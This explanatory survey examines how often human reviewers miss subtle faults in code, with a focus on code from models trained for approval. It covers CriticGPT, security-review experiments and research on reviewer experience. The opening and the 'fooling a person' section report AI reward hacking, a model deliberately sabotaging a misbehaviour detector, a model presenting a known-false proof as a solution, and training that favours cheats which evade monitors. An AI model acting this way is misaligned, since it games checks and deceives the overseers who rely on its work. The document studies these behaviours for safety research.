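An experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, suggests that a model that learns to cheat in training can start to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the researchers' account. They gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The other misbehaviour began at the same point as the cheating. When they asked the model to work on the code for that same research project, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misbehaviour. RLHF on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Making it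 impossible to cheat in the environments helped.

### No measurement of readability before and after

No published study appears to compare the readability of a model's code before and after reinforcement learning. The only known data on how often people miss errors in code before and after such training come from Wen and colleagues' ten programmers. The mathematics result makes a readability comparison more important, because the text in that case became unreadable even though training did not reward obscurity.

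*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compares models' code with human code using an automated readability score, on which the two were generally comparable. On samples from complex real-world software, every model's average was above the human average, and each model's code scored higher in between 51.3% and 64.7% of the pairings. So these models did not write the unintelligible text that Kirchner and colleagues saw late in training. But readable code can still be wrong, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

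*Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) fine-tuned models to restore deliberately obscured programs and scored the results for readability and behaviour. After fine-tuning, Ministral often had the highest readability scores even though it was worse at preserving what the programs did. GPT-4.1-mini wrote slightly less polished code that was much more faithful to the originals.

Developers may soon reward readability directly. *Back to the Future* (2026) presents a measure that agrees closely with human readability ratings and proposes using it to train language models further. A model can game such a measure too. Jackson and colleagues mention splitting code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score, which would have lowered the scores Wen and colleagues used to judge their trained model's code harder to read. Even a real gain in readability could raise the miss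 rate if the reward for correctness stayed weak, because wrong programs would look better too.

### From fooling a test to fooling a person

Code can game a test without misleading a reviewer. A program that returns a stored list of expected outputs passes all its tests, but a programmer who opens the file should see that it contains a list instead of a calculation. The wrong programs that got past Wen and colleagues' reviewers were real attempts at the problem and had no such giveaway.

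The crude kind of gaming fools people who never read the code, however skilled they are. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed that some reviewers of very large changes rely on the automatic test run, so code that games the tests also fools these reviewers. A reviewer who writes her own test, even a simple one, would expose a stored list of answers unless she happened to choose an input on the list.

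A model may also present a failure as a success in readable output. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4 on a theorem-proving task. The model worked out in its private notes that the theorem could not be true, then gave what Anthropic calls a "superficially reasonable solution". This is a single case from mathematics, and it doesn't show whether a mathematician would have believed the proof. It differs from a simple programming mistake because the model's notes already contained the reason to reject its answer.

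Developers' attempts to stop gaming could make it harder to detect. If they penalize only the cheats that a monitor catches, training favours cheats that the monitor misses. This process was deliberate in the prover-verifier game, and the later sneaky solutions had smaller flaws that people apparently found harder to spot. Fixing the tests to remove the opportunity to cheat doesn't create that pressure towards hidden cheats.

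## Paid reviewers with fifty minutes and inserted bugs

Wen and colleagues gave their reviewers ten minutes per program, and more time might have helped. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which paid contractors reviewed ChatGPT answers containing inserted bugs. The contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes per answer but caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did.

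The study didn't test the same contractors with a shorter limit, so it can't show how much the extra time helped. The fifty minutes also included writing up the review. But the result counts against the idea that an unhurried programmer who can run the code will find most of its bugs.

### The reviewers and what counted as a catch

The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for its training, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. The code was short. Answers in the data that McAleese and colleagues describe averaged between 300 and 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines, so a typical reviewer had roughly a minute per line.

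Each reviewer wrote a critique, a set of comments attached to passages of the code. Another contractor then rated whether the critique mentioned the known bug. This contractor had a description of the bug but did not know who or what had written the critique.

This test is stricter than the one Wen and colleagues used. Their reviewers got credit for calling a program wrong even if they misdiagnosed the fault, whereas a reviewer here who rejected the code for a different problem was counted as missing the bug. The two studies' miss rates therefore can't be compared directly.

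### How the contractors inserted bugs

A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to introduce a subtle bug and explained the bug as if she had caught it in code review. In the paper's example, a function should return a list of *n* empty lists. The original code builds each inner list separately. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, which in Python repeats the same inner list *n* times. For *n* = 3, both versions print three empty lists, so a simple test passes. But in the altered version, an item added to one list appears in all three.

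The contractor then ran a model critic on the altered code. McAleese and colleagues asked that the critic miss the bug in at least one of three attempts; otherwise the contractor was supposed to try a trickier one. If the critic catches a bug with probability *c* on each independent attempt, the bug survives this filter with probability

1 − *c*³.

The rule keeps 87.5% of bugs that the critic catches half the time and 27% of those it catches 90% of the time, so it mainly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce it strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

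Natural errors are not filtered this way, and each may involve more than one place in the code. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ considerably from natural ones, and say they did not investigate complex bugs spread over many lines.

They also used a set of natural bugs, taken from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear fault.

| | Inserted bugs | Bugs people had already caught |
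|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | A contractor | ChatGPT |
| How it got into the set | A critic usually had to miss it at least once in three attempts | A rater noticed it and gave the answer a low score |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |

Neither set includes natural bugs that every human rater missed, which are the ones that matter most for approval-optimized code.

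Code with one inserted bug may also contain others. In the illustration, another function, `reverse_list`, as printed returns the list without its last item. The contractor's explanation mentions only the repeated inner list. A reviewer who reported only the `reverse_list` error would have received no credit for catching the known bug.

### Why train a critic on planted errors?

McAleese and colleagues needed the inserted bugs to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that writes critiques of code. They trained it with RLHF, so it could in principle learn to write critiques that merely sound right. A rater comparing two critiques of unmodified code may prefer the better-written one, fail to check an obscure claim, or overlook a fault that both critiques missed. But a rater who has just inserted a bug can easily tell which critique found it.

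Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in the automatic evaluations. But training on inserted bugs also taught the version of CriticGPT without the extra search step described below to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

### Why the contractors missed so many

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write a critique, caught "substantially more" inserted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues show the three catch rates in a bar chart without printing the numbers. The filter should have worked against the models, since it favoured bugs that a model critic sometimes missed. But CriticGPT also had an advantage, because most of its training data contained bugs made in the same way.

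After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the gap to three causes, in this order:

1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments than they made when a model helped them.
2. They sometimes lacked the domain knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

This ranking is a judgment, with no count of how many misses each cause explains. If it is right, thoroughness mattered more than knowledge. Some contractors may have stopped after finding one serious problem, which would make sense if one was enough to mark an answer down. Manuals would help only a reviewer who already suspected a particular line.

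McAleese and colleagues write that it is "surely possible" to find people who would outperform the models. They describe their contractors as representative of the experienced people OpenAI used in production, and don't break down the results by experience. The study therefore measures how well a working labelling team performed, but not how well an expert in the relevant library would have done.

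### What changed when a critic helped

In the assisted condition, contractors received a critique that a model had already written. They could keep, delete or edit its comments and add their own. They mostly filtered the model's findings, keeping comments unchanged or deleting them more often than they edited comments or added new ones.

Contractors using CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted contractors reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than unassisted contractors did.

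On bugs people had already caught, raters preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one in 60.4% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this as assisted people outperforming unassisted people 60% of the time. The figure measures how often raters preferred a critique, not how many more bugs assisted reviewers caught. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a nonexistent problem in the critic's output.

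A reviewer using CriticGPT has to separate real vulnerabilities from its other complaints. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, but it checked only whether the file's full path started with those characters. Files in a similarly named folder, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass. CriticGPT correctly identified this flaw, which a test with one file inside the folder and another somewhere quite different would have missed. But its critique also listed the function's read-only file access as a problem and described all of its points as ones that "must be addressed".

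Longer critiques catch more bugs and contain more false claims. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + (length modifier × number of highlighted passages).

A larger modifier favours critiques that flag more of the code. The standard setting produced four highlighted passages on average. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for human reviewers.

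### The answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

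The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, whereas the 6% comes from a check that did not depend on a critic's report. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that critiques made people four times better at finding faults. Suppose 6% of all the answers had a fault any second reader would notice, and the critic flagged 25% of the answers, including all of the faulty ones. Reviewers would then mark down 6 of every 25 flagged answers, or 24%, even if the critiques had not helped them find faults. The critic would still be useful for choosing which answers deserve a second look. Most of these answers were also not code, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often programmers miss bugs.

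### A test on competition problems

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to the conditions Wen and colleagues studied, because it used natural errors in solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors saw two model-written solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to choose the correct one without running the code.

Critiques helped the contractors slightly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was too weak for the hard problems. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each one, but the critic made only one attempt to find the fault in the wrong solution. The critic was an early version without the search step, so a stronger one might have helped.

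The negative result limits how far the success with inserted bugs generalizes. CriticGPT helped people review short answers to everyday requests, but on hard algorithmic puzzles, where a wrong solution can look plausible throughout, the early critic usually couldn't find the error either.

### When a critique narrows the search

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested code review assistance on 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The researchers inserted 48 issues into 12 small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews. Developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a ChatGPT review, and some from a review that listed every inserted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but presented them as automatically generated.

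| Starting point | Inserted issues already listed | Inserted issues in the final review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% (median) |
| ChatGPT's review | 42% (average) | 50% (median) |
| Complete review | 100% | Usually 100% |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review had a large head start but did no better than those who started from nothing. If they had kept everything ChatGPT found and then caught half of the remaining issues, as unaided developers would, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%, which means they found about one in seven of the issues ChatGPT had missed. This calculation is rough, because it mixes an average with a median and the remaining issues may have been harder to find. But the developers' comments also suggest that those given ChatGPT's review searched more narrowly, since they commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484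 for those who started from nothing.

Developers given the complete review kept nearly all of it, so they evidently accept valid findings. In both studies, the quality of an assisted review depended heavily on what the critic had found. The critic models in McAleese and colleagues' study caught more bugs than people did, and people wrote better critiques with their help. In the later experiment, ChatGPT's reviews covered less than half of the inserted issues, and using them made no measurable difference.

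The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Based on Tufano and colleagues' regression, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review runs from about half to about double the odds of finding an issue. Years of experience had no significant effect either. Ten additional years multiplied the odds by an estimated 0.84, with an interval from about 0.55 to 1.30. The analysis did not test whether experienced developers used the automated review better than others. Most of the inserted issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, that would not have made the program return a wrong answer.

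Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted her own comments. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives some reason to expect that combining human and automated review would help. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, while about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful issues. These comments concerned code quality in general, so they don't establish that people and models miss different bugs.

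Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that waited for questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

### Newer critics with access to the whole project

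OpenAI's later code reviewer can run code and read an entire project. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", since it was designed for simpler tasks. They also argue that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. If *p* is the chance that a comment is correct, their estimate of its value is

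*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *S* is the cost the comment saves if it is right, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the further damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth making only if *p* is above (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). With invented costs of 60 minutes saved, 5 to check and 10 for a false alarm, the threshold is about 21%.

A reviewer tuned this way will leave out some real bugs because its confidence in them is too low. Trębacz and colleagues accept these omissions but warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. The omitted bugs are likely to include subtle ones, which a human reviewer most needs a prompt to recheck.

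The reviewer may also be weaker on code written by models. It found more of the known issues in human-written code than in code by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Developers changed their code after 46% of its comments on purely Codex-written changes and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. Like McAleese and colleagues' set of natural bugs, their test of known issues leaves out problems that people missed.

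Acceptance rates vary widely elsewhere. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI review agents and 56.5% of those from people. A low rate could mean that developers were sensibly discarding bad advice or ignoring good advice. Neither study compared how many bugs human reviewers caught with and without the tool. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites Tufano and colleagues' experiment when warning against over-trusting model reviews.

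### Do better programmers gain more from help?

An experiment on debugging suggests that less experienced programmers may benefit more from a language model's help. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices solved clearly more problems with a model, whereas experienced programmers did somewhat better without one. But programmers with strong experience in Eiffel, the language used in the experiment, seemed to benefit most from the model, and the researchers call their results too coarse for firm conclusions. Participants had to fix bugs, which is a different task from deciding whether a program contains one.

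*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) measured Python proficiency with a test instead of by years of experience. Programmers then repaired faulty code using either Python's standard error messages or explanations that a model had rewritten. The programmers found the rewritten explanations better, but their repairs did not reliably improve. Subtly wrong code is a harder case because it often produces no error message.

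More experienced programmers may be more sceptical. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), participants with three years of programming experience rated a model's explanations of faults lower than participants with one year did. The researchers attribute this to better critical thinking, but ratings alone can't show whether the more critical group judged the explanations more accurately.

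Agreement with a model is an equally poor measure of reviewers' accuracy. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with a model's recommendation to accept or reject each one. Participants agreed with the model most often, 89.22% of the time, when it added review comments. When it also explained which parts of the code had led to its advice, they trusted it more but agreed with it less. The researchers suggest that fuller explanations may have prompted people to question the advice. That would help reviewers if they questioned mainly the wrong recommendations, but agreement rates don't measure this.

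In an experiment with 86 Python programmers, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that low-quality explanations made participants less accurate and more confident.

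## Whether experience helps reviewers find planted flaws

OpenAI's contractors missed many inserted bugs despite a median of five years' experience with Python, but nobody compared the more experienced contractors with the rest. Security researchers have made that comparison by giving developers code with known security flaws and checking whether those with more years in the field find more of them. In these studies, years of experience predict very little, while telling reviewers to look for security problems makes a large difference. But better programmers did catch more flaws in experiments on debugging and inspection that compared novices with professionals or measured ability directly.

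People wrote the code in all of this research, so it can show how skill affects the miss rate but not the detection gap.

### Two versions of the same mistake

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of Java online. The code managed employees' holidays and failed to check what the user typed before using it. The experiment had two versions of this mistake.

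Eighty developers saw a version of the program that inserted an employee ID directly into a database query. An attacker could type query language in place of the ID and make the database return records it should not. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and popular culture. The other 66 developers saw a version that multiplied the number of extra holiday days an employee wanted to buy by a price, without checking that the number was positive. An employee who entered −5 days would receive money instead of paying it.

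Of 80 developers, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, and 14 of 66 (21%, although the paper's text gives 18%) found the negative number. Braz and colleagues report that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but seven is the ratio of the odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52). The share who found it was about three times as high.

The negative-number flaw is much more like the faults that Wen and colleagues' reviewers missed. The code looks ordinary and runs normally, but it fails on an input that few people would try. Developers who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice. Those who caught the negative-number flaw more often described a routine, such as always checking what users can type in. If approval training removes the errors that reviewers recognize on sight, as Wen and colleagues argue, more of the remaining faults would be like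 the negative-number flaw.

Braz and colleagues also hid an ordinary bug in the code, an unusual case that the program handled wrongly. Of the 146 developers, 76 found it, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to find the security flaw. If general ability or effort decided who found what, the same people should have tended to find both. A group this size could be too small to reveal a weak link, but the result suggests that developers who catch one kind of fault are not much more likely to catch another.

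### Telling reviewers to look

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the developers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. Eight developers explained that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

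The warning came with a second look at the code, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, solved this problem by randomly assigning 150 developers to different instructions for a single review. The 160 lines of Java registered users for a web service and contained two flaws. When a database query failed, the program logged the whole query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can now break quickly. One group of 33 received ordinary review instructions. Another group of 41 was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability.

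| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) | 19% |
| Negative number of days | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) | 68% |
| MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 39% |
| Password in the log file | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 54% |

The table compares two reviews by the same developers for the SQL injection and the negative number, but it compares separate groups for MD5 and the log file.

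*Less is More* reports an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a vulnerability, but this figure is also a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Across both flaws, the share found was 12% without a security instruction and 54% with one, with or without a checklist, which is about four and a half times as high.

Random assignment makes it possible to roughly separate attention from skill. The two groups should have had similar knowledge of security, so the 40-point difference for MD5 comes from developers who could recognize the flaw but would not have reported it without a prompt. Lack of knowledge probably explains more of the remaining misses. Most of the prompted developers who still missed MD5 blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. For the log file, more said they had overlooked the code than said they lacked the knowledge.

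Experienced developers evidently don't look for security flaws routinely. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners, 84% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. When asked which issues they focus on in review, nine mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it, though some may have said so because it sounded responsible.

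Wen and colleagues' reviewers knew that their job was to decide whether each program was correct, so they presumably had most of the benefit of being told to look for faults. They still missed nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. It might have helped to warn them more specifically, for instance that the program probably handles easy inputs and fails on unusual ones, but nobody has tried this.

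The prompts may also have led reviewers to flag code that was fine, which these experiments don't measure. Everyone reviewed flawed code, and the results count only the planted flaws, so it's unclear whether prompted reviewers were better at telling good code from bad or just readier to complain.

### Why the checklists added little

Another 76 developers in *Less is More* received the security instruction and a checklist. 35 of them got 22 questions adapted from a list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. The other 41 got a shorter version with seven questions that fitted the code. Both versions covered the two planted flaws, and the software warned developers who left questions unanswered.

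| Instructions | Found MD5 | Found the password in the log file |
|---|---|---|
| Look for security issues | 61% | 46% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 57% | 46% |
| The same, with seven questions | 68% | 46% |

A checklist can point a reviewer to the right line, but she still has to recognize the flaw. One developer who did not flag MD5 explained, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice." A few others read the list only after finishing the review or ignored it.

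Checklists may still be useful. For the seven-question list and MD5, the paper's regression gives a 95% confidence interval from a bit under half to about four times the odds of finding the flaw with the instruction alone. A moderately helpful checklist could easily have produced these figures. The questions also concerned security topics. A checklist for subtly wrong programs could instead name inputs to try, such as a negative number, an empty list or a single item, which would give the reviewer a test to run even if she didn't yet suspect a fault.

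### Years of work and security habits

The best-known null result for experience comes from Edmundson and colleagues (2013), who hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, some of them SQL injections. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so reviewers may have differed partly in how willing they were to report a problem. Braz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that manual security review is not very effective.

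Thirty people are too few to settle whether experience helps. If the true correlation between experience and flaws found were 0.3, large enough to matter when choosing reviewers, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three.

Braz and colleagues had around 150 participants in each of their two experiments and used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of finding a flaw when the others are held constant. Neither years as a professional developer nor years with Java had a significant effect in either experiment.

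The habit of considering vulnerabilities while writing code did matter. In the 2021 experiment, developers rated how actively they did this, and each step up the scale multiplied the odds of finding the flaw by about 2.9. In *Less is More*, each step multiplied the odds of finding the password in the log file by about 2.3, but the habit had no significant effect for MD5. The models included more than a dozen background variables, so one could easily reach significance by chance, but the same one is less likely to do so in two experiments. By contrast, how often developers had reviewed code in the past year was significant in 2021 but not in 2022.

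Developers in *Less is More* rated their habits after the researchers had revealed the flaws, so someone who had just learned that she missed both might have rated her habits more modestly. The 2021 result is more trustworthy because those developers answered before they learned that the code contained a vulnerability.

Tested separately, however, experience with security incidents, responsibility for security at work, and attention to vulnerabilities during design, coding and review were each related to finding the MD5 flaw. These characteristics often occur together, so a regression that includes all of them may not detect the effect of any one. The finding that only attention to vulnerabilities while coding mattered, and only for one flaw, therefore probably understates how much practical involvement with security helps.

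The estimated effect of years of experience may have the same problem, because the regressions compare developers who report the same security knowledge and habits. If people acquire these through years of work, holding them equal removes the main way experience would help.

The estimates are also imprecise. For the log file, each step up the experience scale (presumably from one band of years to the next) multiplied the odds by 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.42. Over three steps, that interval would allow the odds to fall to a third, nearly triple, or change by any amount in between. If each step raised the odds by half, a study this noisy would detect the effect only about six times in ten.

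The participants may also have been too similar. About 70% in each experiment had at least three years of professional experience, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment didn't finish it. If weaker beginners were more likely to give up, the beginners who remained would have been unusually capable for their experience, which would have narrowed the gap between them and the veterans.

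While preparing *Less is More*, the researchers showed the code to two security engineers, one with five years of experience in security and the other with two. Both engineers pointed out both flaws before reading the checklist. This suggests that two years of security work can be enough to find such flaws, but there were only two engineers, and they knew that the task was about security.

### Which reviews missed defects in Chromium OS

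Experiments like these use short pieces of code that nobody has seen before. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews from Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system. They searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for security terms, read the matches, and identified 516 reviews in which reviewers had caught a security defect. They then traced defects in the project's bug tracker back to 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved a change containing a security defect.

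This case-control study collected defects that reviewers caught and defects they missed, then looked for differences between them. The researchers collected the two groups in different ways, so 516 out of 890 is not an estimate of the share of defects that reviewers catch.

Paul and colleagues measured experience by how many of the project's reviews a person had already taken part in. More experienced reviewers were less likely to catch a defect, with an odds ratio of 0.99 for each additional review. The model allowed the effect of experience to vary along the scale, so this ratio can't be multiplied up to estimate the effect of many more reviews. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't build the skills needed to find security defects.

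Another possibility is that experienced reviewers are assigned harder changes. The type of defect made an enormous difference:

| Type of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught defects that were visible in a few lines and missed those that required running the code or understanding much more of it. The regression didn't control for the type of defect, so if senior reviewers handled more of the changes whose defects depended on distant code, they would appear to be worse at finding defects even if they were better.

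Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews (odds ratio 1.83). General reviewing experience had the opposite association with detection in the same data, so counting only a reviewer's years or reviews would miss the kind of experience that seemed to help.

Reviewers were also somewhat more likely to catch defects in files with higher cyclomatic complexity. If complexity hides errors, as Wen and colleagues suggest it did in their experiment, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps reviewers take more care with a file that looks difficult. The measure also describes the whole file, which may be complex in places unrelated to the change.

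### Students against professionals

Most of Wen and colleagues' reviewers were students, so it matters how students compare with professionals. Feitelson's *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews decades of such comparisons, including fault-finding experiments by Gugerty, Basili and Selby, Bishop, and McMeekin, some with other colleagues.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
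|---|---|---|---|
| Gugerty, 1986 | 10 novices, 10 experts | Find a bug in a program | Experts were faster and better |
| Basili and Selby, 1987 | 42 students, 32 professionals | Compare code reading with testing | Reading worked better for professionals |
| Bishop, 2008 | 34 students, 13 professionals | Debug spreadsheets | Professionals were more methodical and found more bugs |
| McMeekin, 2009 | 36 students, 26 professionals | Find defects with three inspection techniques | The groups differed significantly, but the techniques did not |

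Basili and Selby's result is most relevant to the programs that got past Wen and colleagues' reviewers by passing their tests. If professionals benefit more from reading code, they have a way to find the fault besides testing, provided the code is readable enough.

These results seem to conflict with the null results from security review, but the two sets of studies compared very different groups. A novice may lack knowledge that any working programmer has. Feitelson describes a study by Ma and colleagues in which only 17% of first-year students learning Java consistently understood what happens when two names refer to the same object. A reviewer who doesn't understand this can't see what is wrong with OpenAI's example of an inserted bug, a Python program that repeats one inner list *n* times. Once she understands it, another ten years of programming won't make that bug much easier to find.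 Experience would then help a lot at first and much less later, so experiments with mostly professional participants would tend to find little effect.

Feitelson mainly argues that "student" and "professional" are only proxies for ability, and often poor ones. Soh and colleagues studied how people understand software diagrams and found that professional status did not necessarily match expertise. In 1968, Sackman and colleagues had already reported large individual differences in debugging performance among both trainees and experienced programmers. When people in the same group differ that much, a reviewer's group is little help in predicting how well she will do.

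### Whether skill narrows the gap

Even if better programmers miss fewer faults overall, they might lose as much accuracy as weaker programmers when the code becomes more misleading. Suppose approval training raises weak reviewers' miss rate from 50% to 70%. If strong reviewers' miss rate rises from 20% to 40%, they still miss fewer faults, but the training has increased their miss rate by the same 20 points. If it rises only from 20% to 22%, their skill also protects them against most of the training's effect.

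Two experiments in Feitelson's review changed the code and compared people at different levels, but their results differ. Bergersen and colleagues gave programmers code to debug in two forms, one using a loop and one using recursion, in which a function calls itself. Less skilled programmers did better on the recursive version, while skilled ones did equally well on both.

Ceccato and colleagues tested 74 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, on code deliberately made hard to understand. The more advanced students did better, but obscuring the code affected everyone similarly. This experiment is the closer analogy if the trained model's errors were hard to catch because its programs were hard to read. Neither experiment involved wrong programs that passed a reviewer's tests, so they show only that both patterns occur.

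Expertise can even work against a reviewer. When Soloway and Ehrlich gave program fragments to novice and more advanced students, the advanced students did better on fragments that followed the usual patterns and conventions, but little better than the novices on fragments that broke them. "Advanced" here meant having taken at least three programming courses, so the result may not hold for veterans. But a reviewer who recognizes a familiar algorithm may assume that its remaining steps are correct, and so miss an error in a program that departs from the standard solution in only one place.

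Adelson found that teaching assistants thought about programs more abstractly than novices did. But when shown a program in outline, novices sometimes did better than the assistants on questions about details, such as which edge of a matrix the program handles first, and many subtle faults are details of this kind.

Experienced programmers may also run a program mainly to confirm what they already think it does. Bednarik and Tukiainen recorded the eye movements of people trying to understand programs with the help of animations of the code running. The more experienced participants, who averaged about six years of programming, read the code first to form an idea of what it did, then ran one or a few animations to check. The others, who averaged about a year and a half, ran animations to find out what the code did. Reading first is usually efficient, but a programmer who has already decided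 what the code does may choose an input that could only confirm that view.

Other evidence suggests that experience does help. When Jeffries and colleagues asked novices and experts to design a program that builds a book's index, the novices missed or ignored subtle end cases, and the experts were much more effective. Crosby and colleagues found that experts concentrate more on the complex parts of a program. Experts also know where programs tend to fail, which should help them find faults in unusual cases, unless they recognize the solution and stop looking.

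### How many reviewers it takes

Edmundson and colleagues concluded that it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability. Braz and colleagues note in *Less is More* that this can make manual review expensive and impractical.

Separate reviewers add up in the same way as independent tests: if a share *q* of developers finds a certain flaw, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Using the shares from the two experiments by Braz and colleagues, a team would need the following number of reviewers for a 95% chance of finding each flaw:

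| Flaw | Without a prompt | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 3 | 2 |
| Negative number of days | 13 | 8 |
| MD5 | 13 | 4 |
| Password in the log file | 98 | 5 |

The figure of 98 is very uncertain because it depends on a single developer who found the password without a prompt. But for three of the four flaws, telling people what to look for would save far more effort than adding reviewers. It would save the least on the SQL injection, which most developers notice without being told.

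As with tests, the estimate is too optimistic if *q* is an average over programs that are not equally misleading. Suppose reviewers miss 48% of wrong programs on average, about the rate for Wen and colleagues' trained model. If every program were equally misleading, all three reviewers would miss about 11% of the programs. Suppose instead that 90% of reviewers miss each of the worst 40% of programs and 20% miss each of the others. The average is still 48%, but all three reviewers would miss about 30% of the programs. The strong correlation between verdicts in Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that their programs were closer to the second case.

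Real teams don't review separately, either. In the Chromium OS data, Paul and colleagues found no significant link between the number of reviewers and whether a review caught the defect. Each reviewer may have relied on the others, or risky changes may have attracted more reviewers.

A second reviewer adds most when she knows something the first does not. The only developer in *Less is More* who found the password in the log file without a prompt worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. A colleague with twice the experience who had not received those emails might well have missed it.

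## Judging machine-written assertions, patches and buggy code

People wrote the flawed code in the security-review experiments, so the results may not carry over to errors that language models make. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 Python programmers judged short checks, called assertions, that models had written. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

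Neither this experiment nor the other studies of machine-written material below compared a model's output before and after approval training, so none of them measures the detection gap. At best, each gives a baseline miss rate for one set of material.

### One right assertion and one wrong one

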